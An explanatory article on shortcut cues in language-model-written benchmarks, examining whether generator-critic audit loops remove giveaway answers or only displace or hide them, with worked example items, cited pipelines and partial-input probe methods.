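# Critic loops in machine-written benchmarks: do they remove shortcut answers or move them?

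## What is a shortcut answer in a machine-written benchmark?

In research on language models, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Developers count how many a model answers correctly and use this score to compare models or to assess an ability such as reading, arithmetic or medical knowledge. A shortcut is a cue, such as the wording of a question or the look of its options, that lets a model or person find the right answer without the knowledge or reasoning that the question's writer wanted to test. Shortcuts make the score less reliable because a model can use them to score well without having the ability.

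Language models now write many benchmark questions, and a second model often checks each question for faults, including giveaways, before anyone uses it. This check may remove the shortcuts, or it may only change which shortcuts remain, in which case the benchmark would look cleaner but measure no better than before.

### Items and the models that write them

An item is one test question together with what a grader needs to score it. A multiple-choice item consists of a question, a list of options, and an answer key, which records the option that counts as correct. The other options are distractors. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes them as plausible-sounding wrong answers that probe for misunderstandings. One of its examples is a question about what heat, light and sound are all forms of, with the options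 fuel, energy, matter and electricity.

Some formats have no answer options. A gap-fill item is a sentence with a word missing, and its key has to list every word that would be right. The key can wrongly include a word that doesn't fit or leave out one that does. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) encountered both errors while building a system that writes English exercises for American schools. In a document item, the solver has to answer from a report or manual provided with the question.

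Writing items by hand is slow, and expensive where the subject needs experts. In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) spent less than $15 on computing to generate new versions of seven subject areas of MMLU, a widely used set of college-level exam questions, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Generated items can also be fresh, which matters because old benchmark items circulate online and end up in training data. A high score may then only show that the model has seen the test. To avoid this, Shashidhar and colleagues collected 7,368 documents that had appeared after 1 March 2025 and released more than 150,000 generated question-answer pairs about them. Machines can also write items in large volumes. Chen and colleagues' system produced 65,735 in about three weeks.

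*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 31.2% included data that a language model had generated. The share has probably grown since.

A model called the generator writes the items, and a model called the critic checks each draft against stated criteria and returns objections or a verdict. In a critic loop, the draft goes back for revision until the critic accepts it or the process reaches a limit.

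### Four kinds of cue

The usual complaint about solvers that exploit bad items is "shallow pattern matching", which in practice means choosing an answer by some feature unrelated to the subject, such as the answer's length, its category or a repeated word. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that even a simple decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no rules, could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA (a benchmark about common misconceptions) with the question hidden.

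People wrote TruthfulQA, so machines have no monopoly on the problem, and the cause was innocent. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a reply from the benchmark's authors, they had first meant it for free-form answers and had written many reference answers as paraphrases of one another to get good coverage. Once someone lists those paraphrases as options, the wrong answers cluster and the right one stands apart. That is the odd-one-out cue, and an invented item shows it in its plainest form:

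> Which material did the shipyard fix to the hull below the waterline? (A) oak (B) pine (C) elm (D) copper

Copper still stands out as the only metal when the question is hidden. Length can also give away the answer, probably because a writer takes more trouble to make the right option exactly true. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. The item asks which components a bacterial cell lacks, and the correct option lists six structures while every distractor lists three. *Shared Imagination* reports that the correct choice is most likely the longest in one class of machine-written questions, though no simple rule of this sort accounted for how often models picked correctly.

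A solver can sometimes pick the odd one out without taking a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses an item whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A solver that sees only the options might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. This inference uses the knowledge that the item tests. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found both kinds of reasoning in the written reasoning of models that saw only the options. A right answer from the options alone is therefore a reason to examine the item, but doesn't prove that it is broken.

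Repeated words are a cruder cue:

> Which device do weather stations use to record wind speed? (A) barometer (B) hygrometer (C) wind-speed recorder (D) rain gauge

In reading comprehension, the overlap is usually between the question and the passage. If the passage says that frost cracked the northern pier and the question asks what the frost cracked, the solver can match the phrase and copy the next few words. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, want questions that require deeper inference than this. In gap-fill items, the overlap is between the missing word and synonyms or definitions of it elsewhere in the text, which Chen and colleagues call "mirror cues".

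Fixed phrases give away gap-fill answers in a different manner. Suppose an item should test whether a reader has understood a narrator's resentment:

> She read her brother's apology twice and decided it was too little, too ____.

Anyone fluent in English writes "late" without having met the narrator. Chen and colleagues cite "badge of ____" as a frame with the same defect, and they argue that language models are prone to it because of how they produce text. The argument is easiest to see in symbols. Let c be the words before the gap and w the word that the generator will hide. The probability of the whole string is

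P(c, w) = P(c) × P(w | c).

A language model writes one word at a time and favours probable continuations, so the word w that it writes tends to have a high P(w | c). But P(w | c) is also the chance that a similar model guesses w from c alone, so the preference for probable words that makes the sentence fluent also makes the gap easy to fill. Chen and colleagues support this with items that failed in their own system, but they did not compare these with human-written items. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown.

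The last cue needs no flaw in the wording at all:

> According to the attached 200-page infection-control manual, which organ does hepatitis chiefly damage?

The item looks like a test of reading a long document, but the solver can answer it without opening the manual. Telling the generator to avoid such questions is not enough. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to write questions that nobody could answer without the accompanying text. Three other models still answered between 18% and 53% correctly without the text, depending on the model and on the dataset used as a pattern for the questions. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark on very long professional documents, started from 3,550 machine-written candidates. The most common reason for rejection was that a judge model could infer the answer without any document,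 from world knowledge, metadata or a leak in the wording.

The filter in *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long case files, flagged a smaller share of questions, 190 of 1,604 (11.8%). Part of the gap may come from the rule for flagging. *RECON* told the solvers to abstain when unsure and flagged a question only if several of them asserted the right answer, whereas Liu and colleagues scored each model separately. Counts of this cue also depend on what the solver knows. The copper option stands out to any solver, but the hepatitis question is a shortcut only for one that has learned some medicine.

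### Hard, correct, free of shortcuts

A developer who reports that an audit improved the items could mean that models now fail more of them, that more of the answer keys are correct, or that fewer items leak their answers. None of these implies another, though people often confuse them.

Some items are hard because they contain errors. *BenchMarker* (Balepur et al.) describes an MMLU-Pro item that asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but a language model that wrote extra distractors for the benchmark added "does not change", which means the same thing. Models split between the two options, which lowers the average score without revealing any gap in their knowledge of physics.

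A high rate of valid items is not evidence that a benchmark is difficult. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading benchmarks, CondaQA (reasoning about negation) and DROP (reasoning about quantities), and refined the instructions over several rounds. When one of them checked the final questions by hand, 72.8% of the CondaQA sample and 88.7% of the DROP sample met the original guidelines. Researchers who compared edited passages generally preferred the machine's edits to the human ones. Yet the machine-written versions were less challenging for language models. Machine-written items are not always easier, since models scored lower on the MMLU replicas of Shashidhar and colleagues than on the original.

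A question can be hard and correct and still give away its answer. Chandak and colleagues reproduce a chemistry question about the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The total is zero because the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains. When Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had to respond without options, it answered 2.89 J/K because it calculated the gas's share and left out the surroundings. The question therefore exposes a real mistake, but nine of its ten options carry the unit J/K, so the correct option, a bare 0, stands out.

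The same thing happens across whole benchmarks. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on unseen items. It scored 39% on MMLU, where blind guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. On the YourBench replica of MMLU, it scored 61%. Models that see the full question do worse on MMLU-Pro and the replica than on MMLU, but the options in those two sets reveal more about the correct answer.

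An item with no shortcut can still be easy or have the wrong answer key, just as a difficult or correct item can lack the other two properties. "What is 17 × 6?" with the options 92, 102, 112 and 122 is trivial, though the options alone give little help in guessing the answer. If the key mistakenly lists 112, the item is also wrong, but it still has no shortcut.

All three properties affect validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability that a benchmark's makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of validity. A critic loop could raise validity by repairing keys, for instance, without reducing leaks, so a claim about shortcuts needs its own evidence.

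### Removed, displaced or out of sight

If a critic flags every item in which the correct option stands out, and the generator revises those items until the critic flags none, three things could have happened to the shortcut.

A shortcut may stop working when one answer option changes. Balepur and colleagues, in their study of reasoning models, show this with a single item, which asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine (the correct answer), a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, chose the engine as the one thing that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model picked the glass bottle as the outlier and got the item wrong.

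The shortcut may have been displaced, meaning that removing one cue left, strengthened or created another. The kitchen item still has an outlier, but it is now a distractor. If a critic loop made the same repair to thousands of items, a solver could learn to avoid the outlier, and the options would again give clues to the answer.

A shortcut may also remain when the test in use no longer detects it. HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue, was notorious for options that gave the answer away, and other researchers filtered it into a cleaner subset named GoldenSwag. Models that are shown only the options and asked to choose do score lower on GoldenSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues first trained a model on the options, it picked the correct answer 93% of the time on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. A developer who ran only the simpler test would have reported a success.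 A filter's results can also go out of date as new models appear. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) removed questions that leading models could answer from memory, but later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could answer some of the remaining questions that way.

To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to keep the unrevised drafts and run a second test that played no part in the loop, on drafts and revised items alike. If the drafts contained a shortcut, the results should look roughly like this:

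| Outcome | Test used in the loop, after revision | Fresh test on the drafts | Fresh test on the revised items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Near chance | Above chance | Near chance |
| Displaced | Near chance | Above chance | Above chance, through a different cue |
| Out of sight | Near chance | Above chance | Above chance, through the old cue |

The column for the loop's own test is the same in every row, so that test alone cannot distinguish between them. A displaced shortcut differs from one that is only hidden in which cue the solver uses, and accuracy does not measure that. The GoldenSwag numbers, for example, are consistent with both possibilities.

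The classifier used to test for shortcuts also has to be refitted as items are removed. *Judging by the Cover* describes an attempt to clean 790 question pairs from TruthfulQA by discarding those that a classifier could solve from surface features. The measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Discarding pairs in an order fixed at the start never brought the AUC below 0.583. Refitting the classifier after every removal brought it down to 0.528, with 476 pairs left, presumably because each removal changes which cues best predict the right answer in the remaining pairs.

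A result near chance can mean that the shortcut is gone or that the answer key is wrong, since a wrong key also stops a solver from finding the "right" answer through a cue. Someone therefore has to check that the revised items are still correct. Chandak and colleagues point out that any one classifier finds only some of the regularities in a set of options, so its accuracy is a lower limit on what the options give away. Calling a shortcut "removed" means only that the strongest test so far has not found it.

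## How does a critic loop audit and revise an item?

A critic loop starts from a source text, such as a medical case report or a school curriculum standard. In outline, drafting, audit and revision then proceed as follows:

```
draft item x from source s
repeat at most T times:
    audit x against the criteria -> verdict, objections
    if the verdict is "accept": keep x and stop
    revise x, using s, the old x and the objections
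if no version has passed: discard x, or fall back on an earlier draft
```

The critic usually fills in a structured record, because a program has to read the verdict to select the next step. The record might hold a true-or-false flag for each criterion, which the program uses to control the loop, and a comment that the generator uses to revise the item, such as "the correct option is the only one that gives a date".

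The limit T is there because some drafts never pass, for instance when the source has too little in it to support a good question. A generous limit has a drawback, though. Suppose that a flaw survives every revision and that the critic overlooks it with probability m at each audit. If the audits are independent, the chance that the flawed item passes within T audits is

1 − (1 − m)^T.

With m = 0.2 and T = 10, this is about 0.89. Audits by one model are not really independent, so the number only illustrates that more rounds give a flawed item more chances to get through. A flaw the critic never detects gets through at the first audit.

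### One model as writer and reviewer

CLAIM, Chen and colleagues' system for writing English exercises, uses the same model for both jobs. Acting first as a "curriculum architect", the model lists three or four likely misconceptions, plans the item, drafts it and goes through a 12-point checklist. This stage includes some protection against shortcuts. In multiple-choice items, the options must have the same grammatical form and similar lengths, within 20%, and the model has to explain what a student who chose each distractor was probably thinking. For a gap-fill item, it writes the complete passage first, then hides one word and rewords any mirror cues, such as a visible synonym.

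A new message in the same conversation then tells the model that it is a hostile reviewer whose task is to find flaws. It still has the draft in front of it and, where the provider exposes it, the reasoning that led to the draft. For gap-fill items the reviewer carries out five attacks:

1. Put every answer in the key into the blank, and delete any that changes the meaning, the register or the part of speech.
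2. Name three to five words that an expert might write, and add those that fit in both grammar and meaning.
3. Read the two or three words before the blank as a phrase. If an average speaker could complete it without knowing the subject, restructure the sentence.
4. Check whether the passage already answers the question, contradicts the explanation or reveals the key.
5. Audit the explanation: recount letters, challenge claims that an answer is unique, and weaken "proves" to "suggests" where the evidence calls for it.

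Only the attacks on fixed phrases and on revealing passages target shortcuts. The others repair the key or the explanation. Multiple-choice items get a lighter check for mirror cues, fit with the curriculum standard, distractor logic, facts and file format. This check has no separate test for an option that stands out by its category, so the shipyard item with copper among three kinds of wood could pass unless the reviewer treated that as a flaw in distractor logic.

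Chen and colleagues chose named attacks because earlier research had found that models correct themselves well when feedback is external and specific, and badly when they only reconsider their own answer. The attacks are specific, but the feedback is hardly external, since it comes from the same model with its earlier reasoning still in context.

CLAIM also revises differently from the outline above. The reviewer makes the corrections itself in one turn, and the system keeps the first draft if this stage fails. A separate commercial evaluator then scores the item. If the score is too low, the system adds the diagnosis to the prompts for later items instead of sending the item back for repair. Each prompt contains three accepted items, three rejected ones and ten rules drawn from past corrections. The system therefore learns mostly from one item to the next, and its gap-fill rules built up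 this way over several rounds of work.

There is little evidence on what the hostile review adds. Only two models wrote gap-fill items both with and without it. With the review, the share of items that passed the evaluator was higher for Kimi K2.5 (84.2%, against 77.9% without it) but lower for GPT-OSS-120B (72.8%, against 76.5%). The samples were small and unequal, and Chen and colleagues decline to estimate an effect from them. The evaluator also grades qualities ranging from factual accuracy to clarity, so even a consistent gain in the pass rate would not show that the review had removed shortcuts.

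### A gap-fill item in two rounds

The invented item below illustrates the attacks. It is meant to test whether a student can recognise a simile, and it goes through two rounds of audit, one more than CLAIM allows.

> "The old dog's coat was like a worn doormat." The writer uses "like" to compare the coat to a doormat, which is a figure of ____.
>
> Key: speech, language
>
> Explanation: The word "like" always signals a simile.

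In the first round the critic objects that "figure of" leads any fluent speaker to "speech", whether or not they have read about the dog. The generator moves the blank to the name of the device. The critic also points out that nobody says "figure of language", and since the blank has moved, both old answers leave the key. The last objection is to the explanation. "Like" can be a verb, as in "dogs like doormats", so "always" is false. The revised item reads:

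> "The old dog's coat was like a worn doormat." The writer uses "like" to compare the coat to a doormat, so the sentence contains a ____.
>
> Key: simile
>
> Explanation: Here "like" introduces a comparison between two different things.

The second audit finds a problem that was already in the draft but did no harm there. The words "uses 'like' to compare" are close to the textbook definition of a simile, so a student who has memorised the definition can answer without reading the quotation. The generator deletes those words.

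The critic's other objection is that "comparison" fits the blank too, and the key omits it. Under the completeness attack the simple remedy is to add the word, but this would ruin the item, because a student can write "comparison" without knowing what a simile is. The generator narrows the instruction instead:

> Complete the sentence with the exact literary term. "The old dog's coat was like a worn doormat." The writer describes the coat with a ____.
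>
> Key: simile
>
> Explanation: Here "like" introduces a comparison between two different things.

This version is better than the draft, and a third audit might well accept it, but a guess made with the quotation covered still has a fair chance of being right. The word "a" rules out "alliteration" and "onomatopoeia", and "simile" and "metaphor" are among the first literary terms that schools teach. None of the five attacks clearly covers this cue, because "with a" is not a fixed phrase and the text no longer defines the answer.

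### Critics that compare the item with its source

A critic that can read the source can catch factual errors that can't be detected from the item alone. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as both generator and critic to build a medical benchmark from recently published case reports. The generator turns each report into a short patient scenario and three to six questions, each with ten options, that reveal the case in stages. The critic sees the questions together with the report, which the solver never sees.

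The critic judges every question on clinical accuracy and cognitive complexity. The accuracy check includes whether the solver has enough information at that stage to reach the answer, whether the question refers to the hidden report, and whether clinical reasoning can eliminate each distractor. For complexity, the critic considers whether the question would challenge an AI assistant working at a clinician's level and whether the distractors are strong enough. It returns a flag and written suggestions for each criterion. The generator then uses the report, the old questions and the critique to rewrite the whole set. Rewriting can introduce a flaw into a question that had already passed, so the next audit has to cover every question again.

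A set passes when all of its questions are clinically accurate and more than 60% of them are complex enough. A set of three, four or five questions can therefore keep one that the critic rates as too easy, and a set of six can keep two. The pipeline discards any set that has not passed after ten cycles.

Of 2,150 case reports, 2,092 produced a set that passed, so the loop discarded fewer than 3%. The low discard rate may mean that the revisions worked, and physicians did rate more questions as accurate when the pipeline included the critic. It could also mean that ten attempts were enough for some flawed sets to pass, as in the calculation above.

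Another instance of o3 then judges the finished sets in two roles. As an auditor, it compares each question with the report. As an examinee, it is told to "erase all memory" of the report and decide whether the visible information leads to the answer. But the report is still in its prompt, and a model cannot forget part of its input on request, so withholding the report would have been a stricter test. The judge rejected a further 223 sets before physicians reviewed the rest. A set that passes the examinee check can be solved by reasoning, but it may also be solvable by a shortcut.

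In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worried mainly about leakage. Their benchmark gives a model the facts of an event, such as an industrial accident, and asks it to propose hypotheses worth investigating. The facts come from finished reports that state the conclusion, so a model called Forge rewrites each report as a context without its conclusion and prepares a hidden set of reference hypotheses. A second model, Audit, checks that the context does not reveal those hypotheses, that the source supports them and that the evidence for them is sufficient.

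For accident reports, the audit fails a context that reveals the official probable cause, contains causal language such as "caused" or "contributed to", reads like a summary of findings, or is too thin to investigate. Without the last check, Forge could pass by leaving almost nothing in the context, because the easiest way to stop a leak is to delete text.

An edit may follow the ban on causal words without achieving the ban's purpose. For example, changing "the valve caused the leak" to "the leak began at the valve" removes the forbidden verb but keeps the hint. The audit might still catch the hint on other grounds, but that depends on the model's judgement.

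Audit lists the problems, and Forge, which keeps the whole conversation, does the rewriting and is supposed to change only what Audit objected to. The exchange ends when the context and hypotheses pass or after a fixed number of rounds. Experts later examined 60 cases from three fields and found that 92% met all four of their criteria, with biomedical cases lowest at 80%. They judged that every context allowed for several hypotheses. This is reassuring, but the criteria did not include whether the context made the hidden hypothesis the obvious choice.

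An ordinary program can do some of the audit, applying a rule the same way every time. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) generates questions for testing systems that search a company's documents. Every answerable question comes with quotations as evidence, and a program confirms that each quotation occurs exactly in its source. The pipeline also measures the word overlap between the question and the passage, and sends the question back for rewording if the overlap is above 0.5, which works against the repeated-word cue. Another check looks for distinctive wording and for questions that list their own answer options. Finally, a model acting as an adversarial verifier checks, among other things, that the question doesn't reveal the answer or point to its location.

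These checks differ in force. The rule for accepting a question is

accept = realistic for the intended user AND every quotation found AND verifier approves.

This rule does not include word overlap. High overlap triggers a repair but is not enough to reject a question, so a question that still shares most of its words with the passage can enter the benchmark if it passes the verifier. The loop discards a question that still fails one of the rule's conditions after two repair attempts.

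Another way to divide the work is to give the wrong options in a multiple-choice item their own writers and critics. For example, given an open question about a chart and its correct answer, several proposer models write distractors, each based on one kind of mistake, such as misreading the chart or reversing cause and effect. A reviewer comments on the distractors, and the proposers improve them. A selector picks the three most challenging, an evaluator checks that only one option is correct, and a refiner repairs the options if the check fails. The last two steps are necessary because selecting for difficulty favours the distractors closest to the right answer, and some of these will also be right.

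If a person wrote the correct answer and models wrote the distractors, a solver may be able to tell them apart by style. Instructions to match the answer's length and capitalisation remove the most visible differences, but the solver could still pick up subtler ones.

The table sets out the criteria side by side.

| Design | General quality | Giveaways | If the draft keeps failing |
|---|---|---|---|
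| Chen and colleagues, gap-fill | Precise and complete key, sound explanation | Fixed phrase before the blank, answer revealed in the passage | One review only; the first draft stands if the review fails |
| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | Fit with the standard, distractor logic, facts, file format | Mirror cues | Same |
| Wang and colleagues | Enough information, no mention of the hidden report, distractors that reasoning can eliminate, difficulty | Weak distractors | Discard after ten cycles |
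| Zhong and colleagues | Hypothesis true to the source, sufficient evidence, detailed context | Conclusions or causal language in the context | Stop after a fixed number of rounds |
| Sharma and colleagues | Realistic user, exact quotations, answerable question, sufficient evidence | Word overlap, distinctive wording, answer or its location revealed | Reject after two repairs |

The critics in the table read the whole item and judge whether it gives too much away. None of them has a solver attempt the item with the question or the passage hidden. Sharma and colleagues do use a solver on questions meant to have no answer in the documents. The solver looks for an answer, and the question enters the benchmark only if the solver fails to find one and a verifier confirms the intended defect.

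### Judging difficulty and measuring it

The critic's rating of a question as sufficiently difficult in *LiveClin* is a judgment call. Chen and colleagues make this judgment more systematic by counting mental operations. An easy gap-fill item takes one, a medium item two and a hard item at least three. But the rule still counts the steps a solver should take, and a solver that spots a cue may skip them all.

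Other loops have a model try the item. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) does this for text anomaly detection, in which the solver usually has to find the part of a text that does not belong. In one example, a sentence in a passage on the benefits of AI in healthcare drifts into ethics. A "teacher" model first writes an easy problem. An "orchestrator" checks that it is clear, coherent, fair and of the right type, and returns it with feedback if it is not. Once the problem passes, a "student" model tries to solve it.

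If the student fails, the problem enters the benchmark. If it succeeds, the teacher writes a harder variant, the orchestrator checks it, and the student tries again. The cycle ends when the student fails or reaches the limit on attempts. Sometimes the teacher cannot produce a harder variant that passes the orchestrator's check. The last valid problem then enters the benchmark, and the student has usually already solved it. Yoa and colleagues built four versions of the benchmark this way with models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama families. Each version has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven kinds of anomaly.

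The student's failure is a measurement, but it is ambiguous because the student may have made a careless mistake or the key may be wrong. Suppose the new variants are no harder than the first problem and the student makes a careless mistake on one in five. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, so most problems would eventually appear too hard for the student. Having the student try each variant several times would reduce this effect. The protocol relies only on the orchestrator to catch wrong keys and ambiguous wording, and the orchestrator's verdict is again an opinion.

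Adding a second, stronger solver helps catch wrong answer keys. If a weak model fails a question and a strong one answers it, the question is probably hard and answerable. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) at Meta built a loop on this idea, mainly to produce training data, though they also intend the method for benchmarks. In their main experiment, a "challenger" model reads a computer science paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric (a list of weighted points that a good answer should contain). After a quality check, a weak solver with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion each have three attempts, and a judge model scores the answers against the rubric. The judge grades the strong solver only if the weak one has scored low enough, which saves computing.

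With W and S for the average scores of the weak and the strong solver, the loop accepts a question when

W < 0.50, S ≥ 0.65 and S − W ≥ 0.20.

A question with W = 0.45 and S = 0.70 passes. One with W = 0.60 and S = 0.95 fails because it is too easy for the weak solver, despite the wide gap. One with W = 0.48 and S = 0.66 meets the separate limits on W and S but fails because the gap between them is too small.

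After a rejection, the challenger receives feedback on which of its earlier questions were too easy, which ones the strong solver also failed and which ones did not pass the quality check. It then writes a new question from a different angle, so this loop searches for a good question more than it repairs a bad one. Each accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average. Among 880 rounds before an acceptance, 80% of the failures were questions that were too easy for the weak solver, and 13% were questions that the strong solver could not answer reliably. The questions tended to start as broad ones about the paper's summary and later move to particular steps of an algorithm, numerical claims or details of the experiments.

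The two solvers scored almost the same on questions written without the loop (0.677 and 0.696), but 0.458 and 0.772 on the accepted questions. Part of this gap follows from the acceptance rule, which rejects every question that doesn't show a gap. Kulikov and colleagues got better evidence from a later test on 100 held-out questions of each kind. Before any training on the new data, the weak model scored 0.630 on the ordinary questions and 0.366 on those from the loop, so the loop's questions were harder for it, and not just because of bad luck on the attempts that decided acceptance.

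The loop was also much harder to pass than the critic in *LiveClin*. It accepted about 2,800 questions from more than 10,000 papers, whereas 97% of the case reports in *LiveClin* produced a set of questions that passed. The comparison is rough because the subjects, criteria and limits all differ, but it fits the failed rounds, where most questions proved too easy once a solver tried them.

The critic was still needed after questions had been accepted for showing the desired gap between solvers. A final quality check cut the 2,800 accepted questions to 1,300, removing those the verifier flagged for leaking references to the particular paper, having too little context or having a malformed rubric.

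Fixed thresholds can also suit one subject and fail in another. When Kulikov and colleagues generated questions from court opinions and other legal documents without the loop, the weak solver averaged only 0.159 and the strong one 0.717. The computer science rule would have accepted most of these questions, but they were too hard to be useful for training, because a model that keeps scoring zero gets no signal about what to improve. For the legal questions, a judge model therefore based its decision on the pattern of five weak and three strong attempts instead of fixed limits. If the weak solver recited the same boilerplate each time, for example, the judge might suggest a question that applied the court's ruling step by step. The weak solver's average rose to 0.283, so here the loop made the questions easier.

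How a shortcut affects a solver test depends on which solver can use it. If the weak solver can, W rises and the computer science rule tends to reject the question. If only the strong solver can, S rises, the gap widens and the question becomes more likely to pass. Both solvers receive the full question and its context, and their scores do not show whether they reasoned to the answer or found it through a leak in the wording.

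## How can one tell whether a shortcut is still there?

A solver that gets a complete item right may have worked the answer out or followed a cue, and its score is the same either way. A partial-input test looks for cues by hiding a part of the item that the solver should need. In a multiple-choice item this is usually the question, leaving only the options, and in a document item it is the document. If the solver still beats guessing, the visible part must contain a cue. Some developers use this test to prune benchmarks. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), for example, drops questions that two of three models answer correctly without the accompanying text.

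The method comes from natural language inference, a task in which a solver reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. In SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and their writing habits made many of the labels predictable without the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained a model on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 70% of the test pairs correctly, while guessing among the three labels would get about a third right. A model given both sentences reached 91%.

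### Prompted and trained probes

In the simplest partial-input test, a prompted probe, the tester shows an existing model only the options and asks for its best guess. A trained probe takes more work. The tester chooses which part of each item to show, cuts every training and test item down to that part, trains a new model on the reduced training items and scores it on the reduced test items (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*).

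Training lets the probe learn patterns specific to one benchmark. If the options are copper and three kinds of wood, for example, copper may or may not be the right answer. A probe trained on thousands of items from the same source can learn how often the odd one out is correct in that benchmark.

Chandak and colleagues built a trained probe by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options alone. They used the benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise they split the test items at random, trained on one half and scored the model on the other. They also used the same model as a prompted probe, giving it the MMLU-Pro options without any training. It picked the right option 23% of the time, compared with 41% after training. Chance is 10%, so the prompted probe detected 13 percentage points of leakage and the trained probe detected 31.

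Raw scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because a blind guess among four options succeeds more often than one among ten. Suppose that a solver can identify the right option in a share k of the items and guesses blindly at the rest. If c is the chance of a lucky guess, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c)/(1 − c).

This k is the chance-corrected score. For MMLU it is (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.19, and for MMLU-Pro it is (0.41 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 0.34. The raw accuracies are only two points apart, but the corrected scores differ much more. The table adds two more of the benchmarks that Chandak and colleagues tested. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions that its makers wrote with help from language models. MMMU-Pro has questions about images, but the probe saw neither the image nor the question.

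| Benchmark | Chance | Trained probe, options only | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| YourBench replica of MMLU | 25%, if it has four options like MMLU | 61% | 0.48 |

Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the leak worse. The order of the three MMLU versions fits this, since a model wrote extra distractors for MMLU-Pro and everything in the replica. But the versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

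The corrected score assumes that the probe either identifies an item's answer or guesses at random among all the options, but many cues only shift the odds. A probe that could rule out five of ten options on every item would score 20%, which gives k = 0.11, without identifying any answer with certainty. Some MMLU-Pro items have fewer than ten options, so the true chance rate c is slightly above 10% and the corrected score is slightly below 0.34.

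### What a prompted score depends on

A model's score with the question hidden depends on the model as well as the benchmark. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's official examination for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, scored 51.5% on the same items, so a test using only Haiku would have missed the remaining shortcuts.

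The wording of the prompt mattered much less. Five phrasings, tried on 400 of the items, changed GPT-5.6's score by about six points. Balepur and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models and found that letting them reason before answering raised choices-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. They still regard their scores as lower limits, because a better prompt might raise them.

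A prompted model can also beat chance without reading the options at all. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of Ovcharov's items, and A happens to be correct on 29% of them. To correct for such habits, let q_j be the share of items on which the model picks position j and g_j the share on which the correct option stands there. Habit alone then earns

q_A g_A + q_B g_B + q_C g_C + q_D g_D.

Llama's position habit alone would give it a score of 28.7%, which accounts for almost all of its actual 29.2%. GPT-5.6 spreads its answers evenly over the four positions, which would give it 25.0%. The other 26.5 points of its score must come from the content of the options.

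Ovcharov also ran a version of the test that doesn't require estimating a model's position preference. He placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy with the correct option at position j is the rate at which it picks j, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 they ranged from 12.2% at A to 65.0% at D and added up to 143%, so Sonnet strongly prefers the last position but also makes some use of the text. For GPT-5.6 the sum was 201%.

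A model may also score well because it memorized the item during training. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested for this in *Artifacts or Abduction* by making the options useless. They showed models the question with the correct answer repeated four times, or with four empty options, and asked for the letter of the correct option. Only a model that remembered the item could do well, and none of the four models did much better than always naming the most common letter. Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it word for word, which nobody could do from legal knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases, but when the question was withheld, it answered those items no more accurately than the others.

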